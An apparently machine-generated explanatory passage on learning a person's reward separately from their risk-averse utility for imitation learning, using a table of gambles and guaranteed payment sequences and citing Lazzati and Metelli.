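| A sure 50, or an even chance of 150 or nothing, once | sure 50 | sure 50 |
| The same choice after receiving 1,000 | sure 50 | gamble |
| The same choice offered twice in a row: first decision | sure 50 | gamble |
| 110 now and nothing later, or 50 at each step | 50 at each step | 110 now |
| A coin decides whether both steps pay 100 or neither does, or it decides which one of them does | indifferent | the coin decides which one |

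The third row shows that the confusion can lead to worse choices. A person with the curved utility would refuse a single gamble but should accept the first of two, because they can adapt their second choice to the first result. This plan has an expected utility of 10.93, while starting with the sure 50 gives at most 10.61. An imitator that put the curvature in the reward would take the sure 50 both times.

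The fourth row involves no chance, so any increasing utility function leads to the same choice. This suggests learning the reward first, from choices between guaranteed sequences of payments. Choices that involve chance can then reveal the utility. For instance, if someone finds 200 euros now and nothing later exactly as good as 50 at each step, their reward fits the square root. With a linear reward, 200 now would be as good as 100 at each step. Doubling every reward and stretching the utility to match changes no choices, so the ambiguity that remains is harmless.

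The wallet test in the second row is less reliable. A person with exponential utility ignores past winnings, as does someone with a curved reward, so only the other tests can tell them apart. A person who gambles more after a win may be treating the winnings as house money, without any stable utility of the total. Even the choice between guaranteed payments can mislead if the person prefers 50 at each step because they have a bill due each time.

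Ordinary recordings rarely include such choices, so an experimenter would probably have to offer them. Without them, an imitator that has neither function can't calculate the accumulated reward it is supposed to remember. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the augmented state would then have to contain the whole sequence of past states and actions.
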